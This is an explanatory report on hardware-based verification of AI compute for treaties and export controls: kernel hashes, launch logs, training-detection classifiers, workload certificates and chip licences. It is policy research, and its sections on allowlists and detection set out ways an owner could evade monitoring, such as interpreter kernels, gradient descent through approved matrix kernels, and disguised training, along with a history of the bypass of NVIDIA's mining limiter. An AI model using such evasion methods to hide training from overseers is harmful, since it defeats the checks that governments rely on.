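AI models with very different abilities use much the same arithmetic. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network made of dozens of similar layers. Each layer multiplies tables of numbers, rescales the results to keep them in a manageable range (normalisation), and turns scores into proportions that add up to one (softmax). Between these steps, the GPU adds or multiplies individual pairs of numbers and copies data.

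Programs therefore launch a small number of kernels repeatedly. In *Accurate and Ultra-Fast Launch-Time Validation of Idempotency for GPU Kernels*, a later paper on their launch-time tool, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) counted 66 different kernels among the 1,570 launches of a PyTorch program. PyTorch ships with hundreds of times as many kernels.

The hash covers a kernel's code, and the code contains neither the weights nor the data. Those are in GPU memory, and the kernel finds them through its arguments. Han and colleagues show how little the code can settle by itself. They wanted to know which kernels a GPU can safely interrupt and restart, and for 490 of the 547 they studied, the answer depended on the launch. One example adds two lists:

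A = B + C

The kernel's hash is the same whether the host passes three separate lists or passes the same list as both A and C. With separate lists, the GPU can stop halfway, start again and get the same answer, but with a shared list the kernel overwrites its own input, so a restart adds B twice to some entries.

### Three jobs with the same list

A company could use kernels for matrix multiplication, softmax, normalisation, element-by-element arithmetic and memory copying to train a language model, and use the same kernels when the finished model answers users. A weather service could use them to train a transformer that predicts tomorrow's temperatures from today's.

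Training computes a gradient for each weight, a number that measures how the model's error would change if that weight changed. The optimiser is the rule that uses the gradients to adjust the weights, usually after each batch of examples.

| | Language model in training | Same model answering users | Weather model in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels on the list | All five | All five | All five |
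| Order of launches | Forward through the layers, backward through them, then an update | Forward only, repeated for each new token | Forward, backward, then an update |
| Launch parameters | Large tables, usually the same sizes in every iteration | Large tables for the user's prompt, then smaller ones that vary with the number of users | Large tables, with sizes that depend on the map grid |
| Data in GPU memory | Text from the training set | Users' messages | Temperature, wind and pressure readings |
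| Optimiser step | Yes | No | Yes |
| Communication between chips | Gradients, in every iteration | Intermediate results, if the model is spread over several chips | Gradients, in every iteration |

Real lists would differ a little more than this. PyTorch has separate kernels for the gradient of softmax, and its "fused" version of Adam, a common optimiser, does the whole weight update in one kernel. The hash of that kernel would be a strong sign of training, but developers don't have to use it, because PyTorch can also do the update with ordinary arithmetic kernels.

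The hashes would be least useful for telling the two training jobs apart, although a treaty would probably treat these two most differently. Based on the rest of the table, an inspector might also ask for the order and parameters of the kernel launches, which a chip could record. A launch log would show only part of the communication, because some of it goes through copy engines and network cards.

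### What launch parameters add

A launch log would list every launch in order, with its time, thread counts and arguments. From this an inspector could estimate how much arithmetic the chip had done. Multiplying an m × k table by a k × n table produces m × n entries. Each entry takes k multiplications and k − 1 additions, so:

operations ≈ 2 × m × k × n

For C = A @ B, with 4,096 rows and columns in each table, this gives about 137 billion operations.

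Thread counts alone are not enough to determine how many operations a kernel did. A kernel that starts one thread for each entry of C will start 16.8 million threads whether k is 4,096 or 64, but when k is 64 it does only about 2.1 billion operations. The value of k is in the kernel's arguments, but the launch hardware receives only their address, so the log would need a copy of the arguments. For a closed library such as cuBLAS, the inspector would also need NVIDIA to explain which argument is k.

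In a language model, A usually has one row per token and B holds the weights. The forward pass therefore costs about two operations for each weight and each token. Training then needs two more multiplications for the same layer. If G is the table of gradients for C, and ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places, the chip computes:

gradients for the weights = Aᵀ × G

gradients for the inputs = G × Bᵀ

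Each of these again takes about 2mkn operations, so the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this ratio as the basic physical constraint on anyone trying to hide training. The ratio would be directly visible in a launch log, where the same three sizes would appear as m, k, n in the forward pass, then as k, m, n and m, n, k in the backward pass.

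Adding up the layers gives a simple rule for a whole training run:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Governments have used such totals as legal thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities". A United States order in force until January 2025 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

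An inspector with a complete log from every chip could probably tell which side of such a line an honest run falls on. Some errors would be small. One round of Strassen's method for multiplying large tables saves at most 12.5%, because it replaces eight smaller multiplications with seven. Many developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass, which can add a whole extra forward pass, or a third more operations. The log's count would be correct, but the total would no longer match the rule above.

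Dishonest runs could be much further off. A kernel can read its loop lengths from GPU memory, and the launch parameters would not show them. Han and colleagues had the same difficulty with their tool, which can read a kernel's arguments at launch but not the contents of memory. It has to treat any launch it can't analyse as unsafe, and it missed 18.54% of the launches that the GPU could have restarted.

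An owner could also inflate the log. A kernel that receives the sizes of a huge multiplication and then stops at once would make the chip look busy with permitted work. Checking how long each launch took would expose the crudest versions of this. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the multiplication of A by B takes at least 0.14 milliseconds, and a launch that finished sooner can't have done it. A launch that took ten times as long might have hidden other work, or it might have been waiting for memory.

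An owner can also spread a run over several data centres or cloud companies so that no single total crosses the threshold. Each log covers one chip, so the inspector would have to collect all the logs and work out which belong to the same model.

Measuring the operations directly would avoid some of these problems. Ansari cites a RAND analysis that found the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and data traffic. But NVIDIA built them for debugging, and software reads them through firmware interfaces that were not designed to resist the chip's owner. Ansari considers trustworthy on-chip metering to be still at the research stage. An electricity meter is no substitute, since Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) say in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that total energy use puts only a weak limit on how much computation a dishonest operator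 might have done.

### Why an allowlist restricts less than it seems

If a list of hashes is weak evidence, a government might try to use it as a restriction instead. The chip would run only approved kernels, and the government would approve only those needed to answer users. In theory, this would make training impossible.

The standard matrix-multiplication function, which cuBLAS provides, shows why this wouldn't work. It does slightly more than multiply. It computes:

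C = α × A × B + β × C

Here α and β are ordinary numbers that the caller chooses. Put the gradients in A, the current weights in C, and in B a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which leaves A unchanged. Then set β to 1 and α to minus a small step size. The result is:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradients

This is gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, performed with the same kernel that is used to answer users' questions. For a weight table with 4,096 columns, on a chip that processes 100,000 tokens between updates, this roundabout method adds about 1.4% to the arithmetic. Better optimisers, such as Adam, also need some element-by-element arithmetic, but so does answering users.

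A strict list of approved kernels could make training harder. Developers often run finished models on 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, but during training they usually keep the weights in a more precise format, because the adjustments are so small that rounding would erase them. If the government approved only low-precision kernels, training would suffer badly, and so would every scientific program that needed precise numbers on the same chip. The owner could also try to get around the restriction by representing a precise number as the sum of several imprecise ones.

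The other gap is that a kernel can take its instructions from data. For example, a kernel could read a list from GPU memory in which 1 means "multiply two tables", 2 means "add them" and 3 means "apply softmax", with each entry also giving the addresses to use. Anyone could then run almost any model by writing a new list, without changing the kernel's hash. The Python interpreter causes the same problem on the host. On a GPU, reading the list could add little work, because each entry would start millions of calculations.

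The government could refuse to approve an obvious interpreter. But many legitimate kernels already accept settings that change what they do, as the α and β above show. No clear line separates flexible kernels from interpreters, so a reviewer would have to judge each one. Analysis like Honeycomb's would only keep an interpreter inside the customer's own memory.

An allowlist can still help a cooperating owner keep out malware. But if it permits the kernels needed to do any AI work at all, it can't restrict a determined owner to a particular kind of AI work.

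### Rebuilding a model from its traces

Security researchers have long studied how much an outsider can learn about a secret model by watching the machine that runs it. Their results show that execution records contain far more information about the model than the hashes do.

Gu and colleagues cite two studies, from 2020 and 2021, that reconstructed neural networks by eavesdropping on the connections between a computer's processors and memory. They say encryption on those connections has since made the attack harder. *InferNet* (2023) uses aggregate profiles of a GPU's activity to infer a network's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers).

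A launch log would make it fairly easy to work out the model's structure, at least for ordinary software. If one launch writes its result to an address and the next launch reads from that address, the inspector can connect the two. The repeated groups of launches give the number of layers, and the table sizes give their width. The inspector may also be able to tell what kind of model it is. A language model's last multiplication normally produces one column for each token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, which a weather model would not need.

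Cruder records, such as performance counters, still reveal some of a model's structure. In *ShadowScope*, Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) recorded these counters while a GPU ran AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and could split the record into one segment per layer. To mark the boundaries, they had added a short, recognisable kernel before and after each real one. They warn that the readings change with a kernel's inputs and settings. WAVE, a 2026 system that reads 24 counters for each kernel, can tell families of inference work apart with 87% to 93% accuracy. According to Rahman and Tajdari, its overhead is 1,200% to 5,300%, so programs take 13 to 54 times as long.

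A GPU's physical emissions can also reveal information about the model. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites research from 2022 and 2026 that recovered the architecture or weights of neural networks from signals such as the magnetic field around a GPU.

These attacks worked on owners who weren't expecting them. An owner who wants to mislead an inspector can add useless layers, change the order of independent steps, or move data between addresses. *CloakLM* (2026) proposes scrambling the layout of a model in GPU memory to hinder thieves, and the same method would presumably hinder an inspector who traces memory addresses.

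Honest owners have reasons to resist as well. A log detailed enough to show a model's architecture may reveal a trade secret, and it may also expose users' text. Some language models send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Gargiulo and Kulp mention studies that reconstructed users' text from the choice of experts. A log of how much work each expert did might leak some of the same information. Hashes alone would be safe to hand over because they reveal so little.

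### Recognising training, and hiding it

Many proposals depend only on whether a chip is training a model. A commonly quoted accuracy for detecting this is 95%, which Ansari attributes to classifiers that learned from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a set of records from a university computing cluster. The classifiers recognised training across ten model architectures from power use, network traffic, and how busy the cores and memory were. The research was published before 2025 and covered users who had no reason to hide anything.

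In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that classifying chips by measures such as power consumption would probably be difficult if a government were trying to hide something. They thought temporary access to the owner's code might make it feasible, because the inspector could then collect correctly labelled examples. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had yet systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate disguise.

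Rahman and Tajdari have since done so, using nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs report about themselves, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic to the host, sampled once a second. They made 1,404 recordings on nine GPU models, and their classifier was right for 98.2% of the 30-second test windows.

Almost half of the training runs in that collection were disguised. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented ways to fool the classifier and retrained it on the results. They slowed the GPU's clock, mixed training with inference, and made training imitate cryptocurrency mining. In the last round, the evader had a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy rated the probability of training below 30%. The most successful of these attacks escaped detection 94% of the time. A classifier retrained on other disguises, but not the one it faced, caught 43% to 87% of this last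 group.

Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. This matters more than the single-GPU results because developers train frontier models on many chips. False alarms could be a bigger obstacle, since the classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows without training. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs doing no training would produce about 300 false alarms every 30 seconds, so an inspector would have to combine many readings before accusing anyone.

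The owner's software reads these counters and could report invented numbers. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200, the H100's successor. They made five-second recordings while running 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data.

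They found that the optimiser step was the clearest sign of training. This step mostly waits for memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. They then tried four disguises, which cut training speed by between 28% and 69%. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the others, and it detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth disguise used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged, and hid these short updates among ordinary inference. The classifier's average detection rate for this disguise had a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 88%. A special rule that looked for the dip in power raised detection to at least 98%.

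All of these results come from a single H200, and Gargiulo and Kulp say that four disguises are far from a complete test. For example, they didn't try an optimiser step built out of matrix multiplications, which would keep the cores busy and might remove the dip.

Kimpson and colleagues considered a meter further from the chips, on the power supply of a whole data centre. Chips training a large model together calculate for part of each iteration and then exchange gradients, which uses less power, so the data centre's consumption rises and falls about once a second. This rhythm drifts as chips warm up or network links slow down, so the researchers borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a signal as its frequency changes. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with the false alarm rate set at 1%.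 The meter had to take at least two readings a second.

Only one of eight disguises worked well, in which the operator varied the amount of work in each iteration so much that the rhythm disappeared. In its most effective form, this hid training in 73% of the five-minute windows, but over a full day the method still caught 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. The disguise also made training inefficient, because an update from a huge batch achieves less per example than one from a moderate batch. In tests on a small language model with 30 million weights, it required 93% more computation to reach the same result. Another version required 267% more, and the method caught every run that used it within six hours.

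These figures depend on the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and they had to invent the model of inference that their method compares training with. They don't know whether the disguise would carry as large a penalty for a large model. Bulk inference on stored documents and programs unrelated to AI can also have a regular rhythm and look like training. An operator could also smooth the power supply with batteries, which some data centres may install anyway to protect the electricity grid.

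Together, the 2026 studies support detection more strongly than Scher and Thiergart's judgement suggests, especially for large runs on many chips. An accurate launch log would be even better evidence. Even if the batch size varied widely, someone who could read the table sizes could identify the backward pass. But the log depends on hardware that no one has built, and an interpreter kernel could make it uninformative. A power meter can't distinguish between kernels, but it would still record the regular changes in power as the chips exchange gradients, whichever kernels the owner used.

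### Which model, on what data, and for what purpose

Better instruments of this kind would help inspectors determine the amount and general type of computation more accurately. An inspector might learn that a cluster performed roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, mostly for training, and that the model was probably a large transformer with a text vocabulary. This may be most of what matters for a treaty that limits the size of training runs.

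Checking a rule about what a model can do requires evidence other than a log of kernel launches. Suppose two laboratories download the same open model and train it further for a day, one on questions and answers about routine medicine and the other on instructions for making nerve agents. If both use the same batch size and number of tokens, their logs can match launch for launch. The kernels, sizes, order, timing and power use would all be the same, and only the numbers the kernels read and wrote would differ.

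The log also can't show which model the laboratories started from. Many models share an architecture, and a company often changes only the weights when it releases a new version. Even the number of tokens can mislead, since a run might repeat the same text many times.

An inspector would have to examine the data or the weights, or test the finished model, to tell the two laboratories apart. A compiler that receives the whole model before dividing it into kernels would reveal more about its architecture than any log, but no more about the text. Snapshots of the weights taken during training could at least show whether the declared data would have produced them.

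## What could be checked instead of the kernels?

An inspector who can't work out a model's purpose from its kernels could ask the owner to declare it, then test whether the declaration is true. Several proposals work this way. Others limit how much a chip computes or which chips it can work with, without identifying what it is computing.

### Re-running parts of a training run

Each training step depends on the previous step's weights, the next batch of data and the code. A developer can therefore show how a model was produced by saving snapshots of the weights during training. In proof-of-learning, the developer also records which examples it used between snapshots. A verifier loads one snapshot, repeats the training on those examples and compares the result with the next snapshot.

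In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit adapted this idea for governments, which can't assume that a developer keeps honest records. As Ansari summarises it, firmware on the chip would save the weights from time to time and hash them, then store the hash or send it to a server that the inspector trusts. For a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each, a snapshot takes up 140 GB and its SHA-384 hash takes up 48 bytes. An owner who later invented a false history could not make its snapshots match the recorded hashes.

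The inspector would re-run only a random sample of the segments between snapshots. If the owner has falsified a fraction f of the segments and the inspector re-runs n of them, then:

chance of finding a false segment ≈ 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the segments are false, re-running 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. In a run of 10,000 segments, that is 3% of the original computation. But if only one segment were false, the check would miss it 97% of the time. Re-running 3% of a large run is also a lot of work: for a run that took 10,000 chips 100 days, it would take 1,000 chips 30 days.

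Those chips would also need the owner's weights and training data. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs, but judged them too inefficient at this scale. He proposed that both sides agree on a neutral cluster they trust. Scher and Thiergart say this would be hard to do.

GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, so because of rounding, two runs can end with slightly different weights even when nobody cheats. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences when comparing them. An owner might design data or code that passes within that tolerance, and Ansari notes that nobody has yet proved the existing schemes secure against such tricks.

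### Workload certificates

A chip could also record what it did as the work happened. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research institute RAND, call such records hardware-backed workload certificates. In outline, a certificate for a day of training could come about like this:

1. The owner declares that the job is training and supplies its code, preferably in a protected environment where the inspector can run tests without copying anything.
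2. System software on the machine, which attestation has shown to be an approved version, locates the weights and the training data in GPU memory. It also checks that the kernels it sees belong to the declared code.
3. The software hashes the code, the data, and the weights at the start and end of the day. It adds the time and the chip's identity, and signs the record with a key that the owner can't use directly.
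4. Later, the inspector verifies the signatures and checks that each day's final weights are the next day's starting weights. The inspector can then test the data or the finished model, after confirming that its hash matches the certificate.

For inference, the weights should have the same hash at the end as at the start.

Even if the medical and nerve-agent laboratories had matching launch logs, their data would have different hashes. The hashes alone wouldn't show which laboratory was which, but an inspector with access to the texts could examine them and use the hashes to check that neither laboratory had substituted a different set.

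The second step is the hardest. An owner could declare that the chip is running inference and leave an untouched copy of an old model in memory for the software to hash, while the kernels trained another model at a different address. To detect this, the software would have to trace which addresses the kernels read and write. So the certificate still depends on someone understanding the kernels, although comparing them with declared code should be easier than guessing the purpose of unknown code. One of the unsolved problems Baker and colleagues list is how to find the code, the model and the data even when the owner has tried to disguise them.

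Certificates also give no information about uncertified work. To detect it, an inspector would have to add up the chip-hours that the certificates account for and ask what the owner could have done with the rest, a method called compute accounting. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If certificates account for 7 million, the remaining 200,000 could supply at most about 7 × 10²³ operations, well below the European Union's 10²⁵ threshold. With the same gap every month, the total could reach the threshold after about 14 months.

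The owner could also exaggerate how long the declared work took. If a job could run at 50% of the chips' top speed and the owner declares 40%, a fifth of the declared time is free for other work. The inspector therefore needs a good estimate of how fast each job could have run, which is another open problem that Baker and colleagues list.

Baker and colleagues don't expect certificates to work alone. Their design has six largely independent layers of evidence, one of which is chip features. Two more use external devices, which either tap the network between chips or measure things such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Those three need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues think owners will probably be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. A hidden data centre can't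 supply certificates, so the inspector would need some of the other layers anyway.

### A second processor in a sealed box

Baker and colleagues warn that states may not trust the supplier of a chip that reports on itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a separate "guarantee processor" to each AI chip or small group of chips. Its design would be open source so that rival states could examine it. The processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, with access to all the instructions and data going in and out and to part of the chip's internal state.

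Both chips and their memory would be inside an enclosure that detects tampering. If someone tried to open it, the system would erase its secrets, including the key that signs its reports, and could blow fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. Guarantee processors in different enclosures could exchange authenticated messages and combine their records. An inspector might then learn that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without learning the exact number or anything about the model's design.

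The processor could enforce rules as well as report. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it might refuse to run a large training job without a valid licence, or stop training if a model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. Depending on the agreement, anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules. The processor could also block the chip if its owner failed to install a firmware update every three months, for example.

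How much of the code the guarantee processor must analyse depends on the claim. It can check a licence's expiry date or the number of connected chips without reading any kernels. To certify a model's training operations, it has to count them and identify which model they belong to. For a claim about training data, it must identify which incoming bytes are text, which are weights and what the kernels do with them. The owner could declare all this, as with a workload certificate, but the processor would still have to test the declaration. Watching the chip's connections may not be enough, because kernels can rearrange data or write new code in memory they reach without going through the processor.

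In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could design and test one version of this in less than two years and retrofit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but say early ones may have to compromise on security and support only simpler rules. Ansari points out that nobody has published an estimate of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic went through another processor.

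### Meters, licences and slower links

A simpler device would just count operations. The H100's existing counters are easy for its owner to interfere with, so James Petrie designed a tougher meter that also works as a lock. Thousands of small security blocks, spread across the chip, each control a piece of circuitry the chip needs. A block has a usage allowance, which falls as the chip works. To renew it:

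1. The block generates a fresh random number, as a verifier does in attestation.
2. The owner sends the number to the licensing authority, which signs it if it approves further use.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into the chip and raises its allowance.

If the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its piece of circuitry and the chip produces errors. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage.

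RAND researchers have described a milder version called offline licensing, in which a chip without a current licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. The authority could also enforce other checks by refusing to renew a licence until the owner had supplied its workload certificates.

Neither a meter nor a licence can show what work the chips are doing. At 40% of top speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day. They would pass 10²⁵ in 29 days even if they only answered users' questions, so the meter's total would look like that of a large training run. Launch logs could distinguish training from answering questions, but this method has the weaknesses of relying on what kernels appear to do.

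Limiting the links between chips would make large training runs harder without counting anything. Scher and Thiergart's example is a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. Text needs little capacity. A group producing 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, would send 0.4 MB per second. Gradients for a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, come to 140 GB every time the groups exchange them. The inspector could verify the wiring by visiting the building, without seeing any code.

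The limit would have to be strict. The US Commerce Department once asked for comments on a limit of 1 GB per second outside an approved group. At that speed, the 140 GB would take 140 seconds, which is far too slow if the groups exchange gradients every second. But some newer training methods exchange data far less often. The computers around the world that trained the model INTELLECT-1 did so once every 38 minutes. At that interval, the transfer would take only about 6% of the time. With a limit of 1 MB per second, still enough for the text, the transfer would take 39 hours. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would stop frontier training and still allow other large scientific computations.

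### How ready the proposals are

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D", or "speculative". "Requires R&D" means that a mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype. The ratings are Ansari's own judgments, based on published work.

| Proposal | What it could show or prevent | What someone must know about the code | Ansari's rating |
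|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and re-running | Whether the declared data and code produced this model | The full training code, to run it again | Requires R&D |
| Workload attestation, including certificates | Which code, weights and data a chip used | Whether the kernels match the declared code, and what they read and write | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor | Anything from location to training data | Nothing for location, a great deal for training data | Requires R&D |
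| Compute metering on the chip | How many operations a chip performed | Nothing | Requires R&D |
| Renewable licences on the chip | Prevents use without continued approval | Nothing | Requires R&D |
| Link limits | Hinders training across many groups of chips | Nothing | Near-term for outside equipment, speculative inside the chip |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Nothing | Near-term |
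| Inspectors visiting data centres | How many chips are there and how they are connected | Nothing | Currently deployable |

Ansari also rates how useful each mechanism would be for a treaty, and finds that the most useful ones are the least mature. On-chip meters, proof of training, guarantee processors and hardware off-switches all get the highest rating and require R&D. Inspector visits are the main exception, but they can't monitor chips continuously.

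Time is also short. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to replace the old. Governments can demand special features only while a few companies make all the advanced chips. Ansari guesses that this period could end between about 2032 and 2036.

### What NVIDIA's tracking service reports

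The closest existing tool is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, which customers install on the host. In December 2025, NVIDIA presented it as an optional service for monitoring GPU health in data centres. On 30 November 2026, shortly before its chief executive was due to testify in Congress on how its chips had reached China, the company made it compulsory for some customers. According to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings*, AI cloud providers outside the United States that rent out NVIDIA's chips must use it, so that US export officials can check where each chip is and whether it is genuine. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement covers only "some" overseas providers. NVIDIA says the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

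The software on the host doesn't report which programs the chips run. According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, it collects details about the machine, such as serial numbers, network addresses, and the driver, CUDA and VBIOS versions. It also takes regular readings, including temperature, power, memory use and traffic between chips. The document lists no kernel names or hashes, no launch records, and nothing that identifies a model or its data.

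Some of the readings do give hints about the kind of work the GPU is doing. One is the share of time that its matrix-multiplication circuits are busy, with separate figures for integers and 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA notes that the integer figure is useful for tuning inference. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised training from similar readings, so someone with Fleet Intelligence data could attempt the same, though NVIDIA's published descriptions don't mention this use. A dishonest owner could try to alter these readings, as with any taken on the host.

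The integrity check relies on stronger evidence, an attestation report that the software obtains from the GPU once a day or on demand and that NVIDIA checks. That report doesn't cover kernels either. NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It monitors H100s but does not attest them, so it presumably relies on the host for their serial numbers.

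NVIDIA hasn't explained how the audits will establish location. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the company gave no start date, and that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, since a customer can rent it from another country. Separate US Commerce Department rules on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, address that problem. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that NVIDIA has announced no penalties for providers that don't comply.

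### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make location checks a legal requirement. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. One way to carry it out, described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, uses the chip's ability to prove its identity. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so:

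greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

A server can check roughly where a chip is without involving its kernels. If a server in Singapore gets the chip's reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore.

The Chip Security Act wouldn't necessarily require this. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the law takes effect to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be software, hardware or physical security, and periodic visits to the buyer's site would count. Rehman objects that smugglers could prepare for regular visits and that inspections should be unannounced. *Nvidia Privately Told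 Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips.

By November 2026, the Senate had put the bill into its version of the annual defence act. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final version. As of 4 December, the final text was not yet public, and both houses still had to pass the defence act, which Congress has done every year for half a century.

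## What happened when chip makers restricted features by firmware or licence?

Chip makers already restrict what customers can do with chips they have bought, usually to protect sales. NVIDIA has slowed cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards, and it charges extra for software that splits one GPU among several users. Intel sold server processors with some circuits locked until the customer paid. These cases are the closest thing to real tests of limiting a GPU after sale, because many customers stood to gain by removing the limits and some succeeded.

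### Why NVIDIA slowed down mining

Gaming cards were hard to buy in early 2021, partly because cryptocurrency miners wanted them too. Miners of Ethereum, then the second most valuable cryptocurrency, earned coins by using GPUs to hash one input after another until a result fell below a set target. A miner's income from a card depended on its hash rate, measured in millions of hashes per second (MH/s).

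On 18 February 2021, NVIDIA announced that the driver for its new RTX 3060 would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about 50% (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). The card went on sale a week later. NVIDIA also announced a separate line of cards without display outputs for professional miners, so the limiter helped it divide the market as well as keep cards available for gamers.

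NVIDIA did not publish the attributes, but Ethereum's algorithm had an obvious one. To compute a single hash, the GPU made 64 reads of 128 bytes each, at unpredictable places in a table of more than 4 GB. An RTX 3060 could compute about 40 MH/s without the limiter, which requires:

40,000,000 × 64 × 128 bytes ≈ 328 GB per second

The card's memory can deliver 360 GB per second. A mining card used almost all of that bandwidth for small, scattered reads for hours, which few other programs do. Miners couldn't change the pattern much because the network rejected any result that didn't come from the exact mining function.

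The limiter also checked for signs of a mining computer. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, mentions checks for cards with no monitor and for cards on the narrowest type of PCIe connection, which miners used to attach many cards to one computer.

### How long the limiter lasted

Some observers doubted the RTX 3060's mining limiter from the start. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* compared it to copy protection and warned that miners needed to hack only one driver to remove the limit from every RTX 3060. NVIDIA replied, as quoted in TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, that users couldn't remove the limiter because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware.

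NVIDIA then switched the limiter off by mistake. Driver 470.05, a test version for developers and Windows testers, contained internal code that removed the limit in some configurations. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported the error on 16 March, 19 days after the card went on sale. NVIDIA had withdrawn the driver by then but could do nothing about copies already in circulation. The card accepted any driver with a valid NVIDIA signature, and this driver had one and no expiry date. The damage was limited because the driver ran on Windows, while large mining companies preferred Linux, and because the check on the PCIe connection still worked.

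NVIDIA repaired the fault with a new driver, 466.27, released on 29 April. From mid-May, newly manufactured RTX 3060 cards would not accept any older driver. Smith guessed that NVIDIA had blown a fuse or two in the new chips so that they would reject older firmware, which in turn would reject older drivers. The repair took about two months, and the cards already sold could keep using the faulty driver. Any check on kernels would face the same rollback problem.

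In late May, NVIDIA extended the limiter to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling explained in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the boxes would carry the label "Lite Hash Rate" because earlier cards with the same names had run at full speed.

Outsiders weakened this version in less than three months. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* reported on 15 August 2021 that a mining program had raised the hash rate from 50% to 68–70% of full speed. Miners could also use the capacity that the limiter left idle by mining a second cryptocurrency alongside Ethereum.

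Unlocking the last 30% took almost nine more months. On 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced a full unlock for some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that an RTX 3080 Ti reached 117 MH/s, up from between 85 and 88. A few owners of other cards saw no improvement, and criminals spread malware disguised as unlocking tools.

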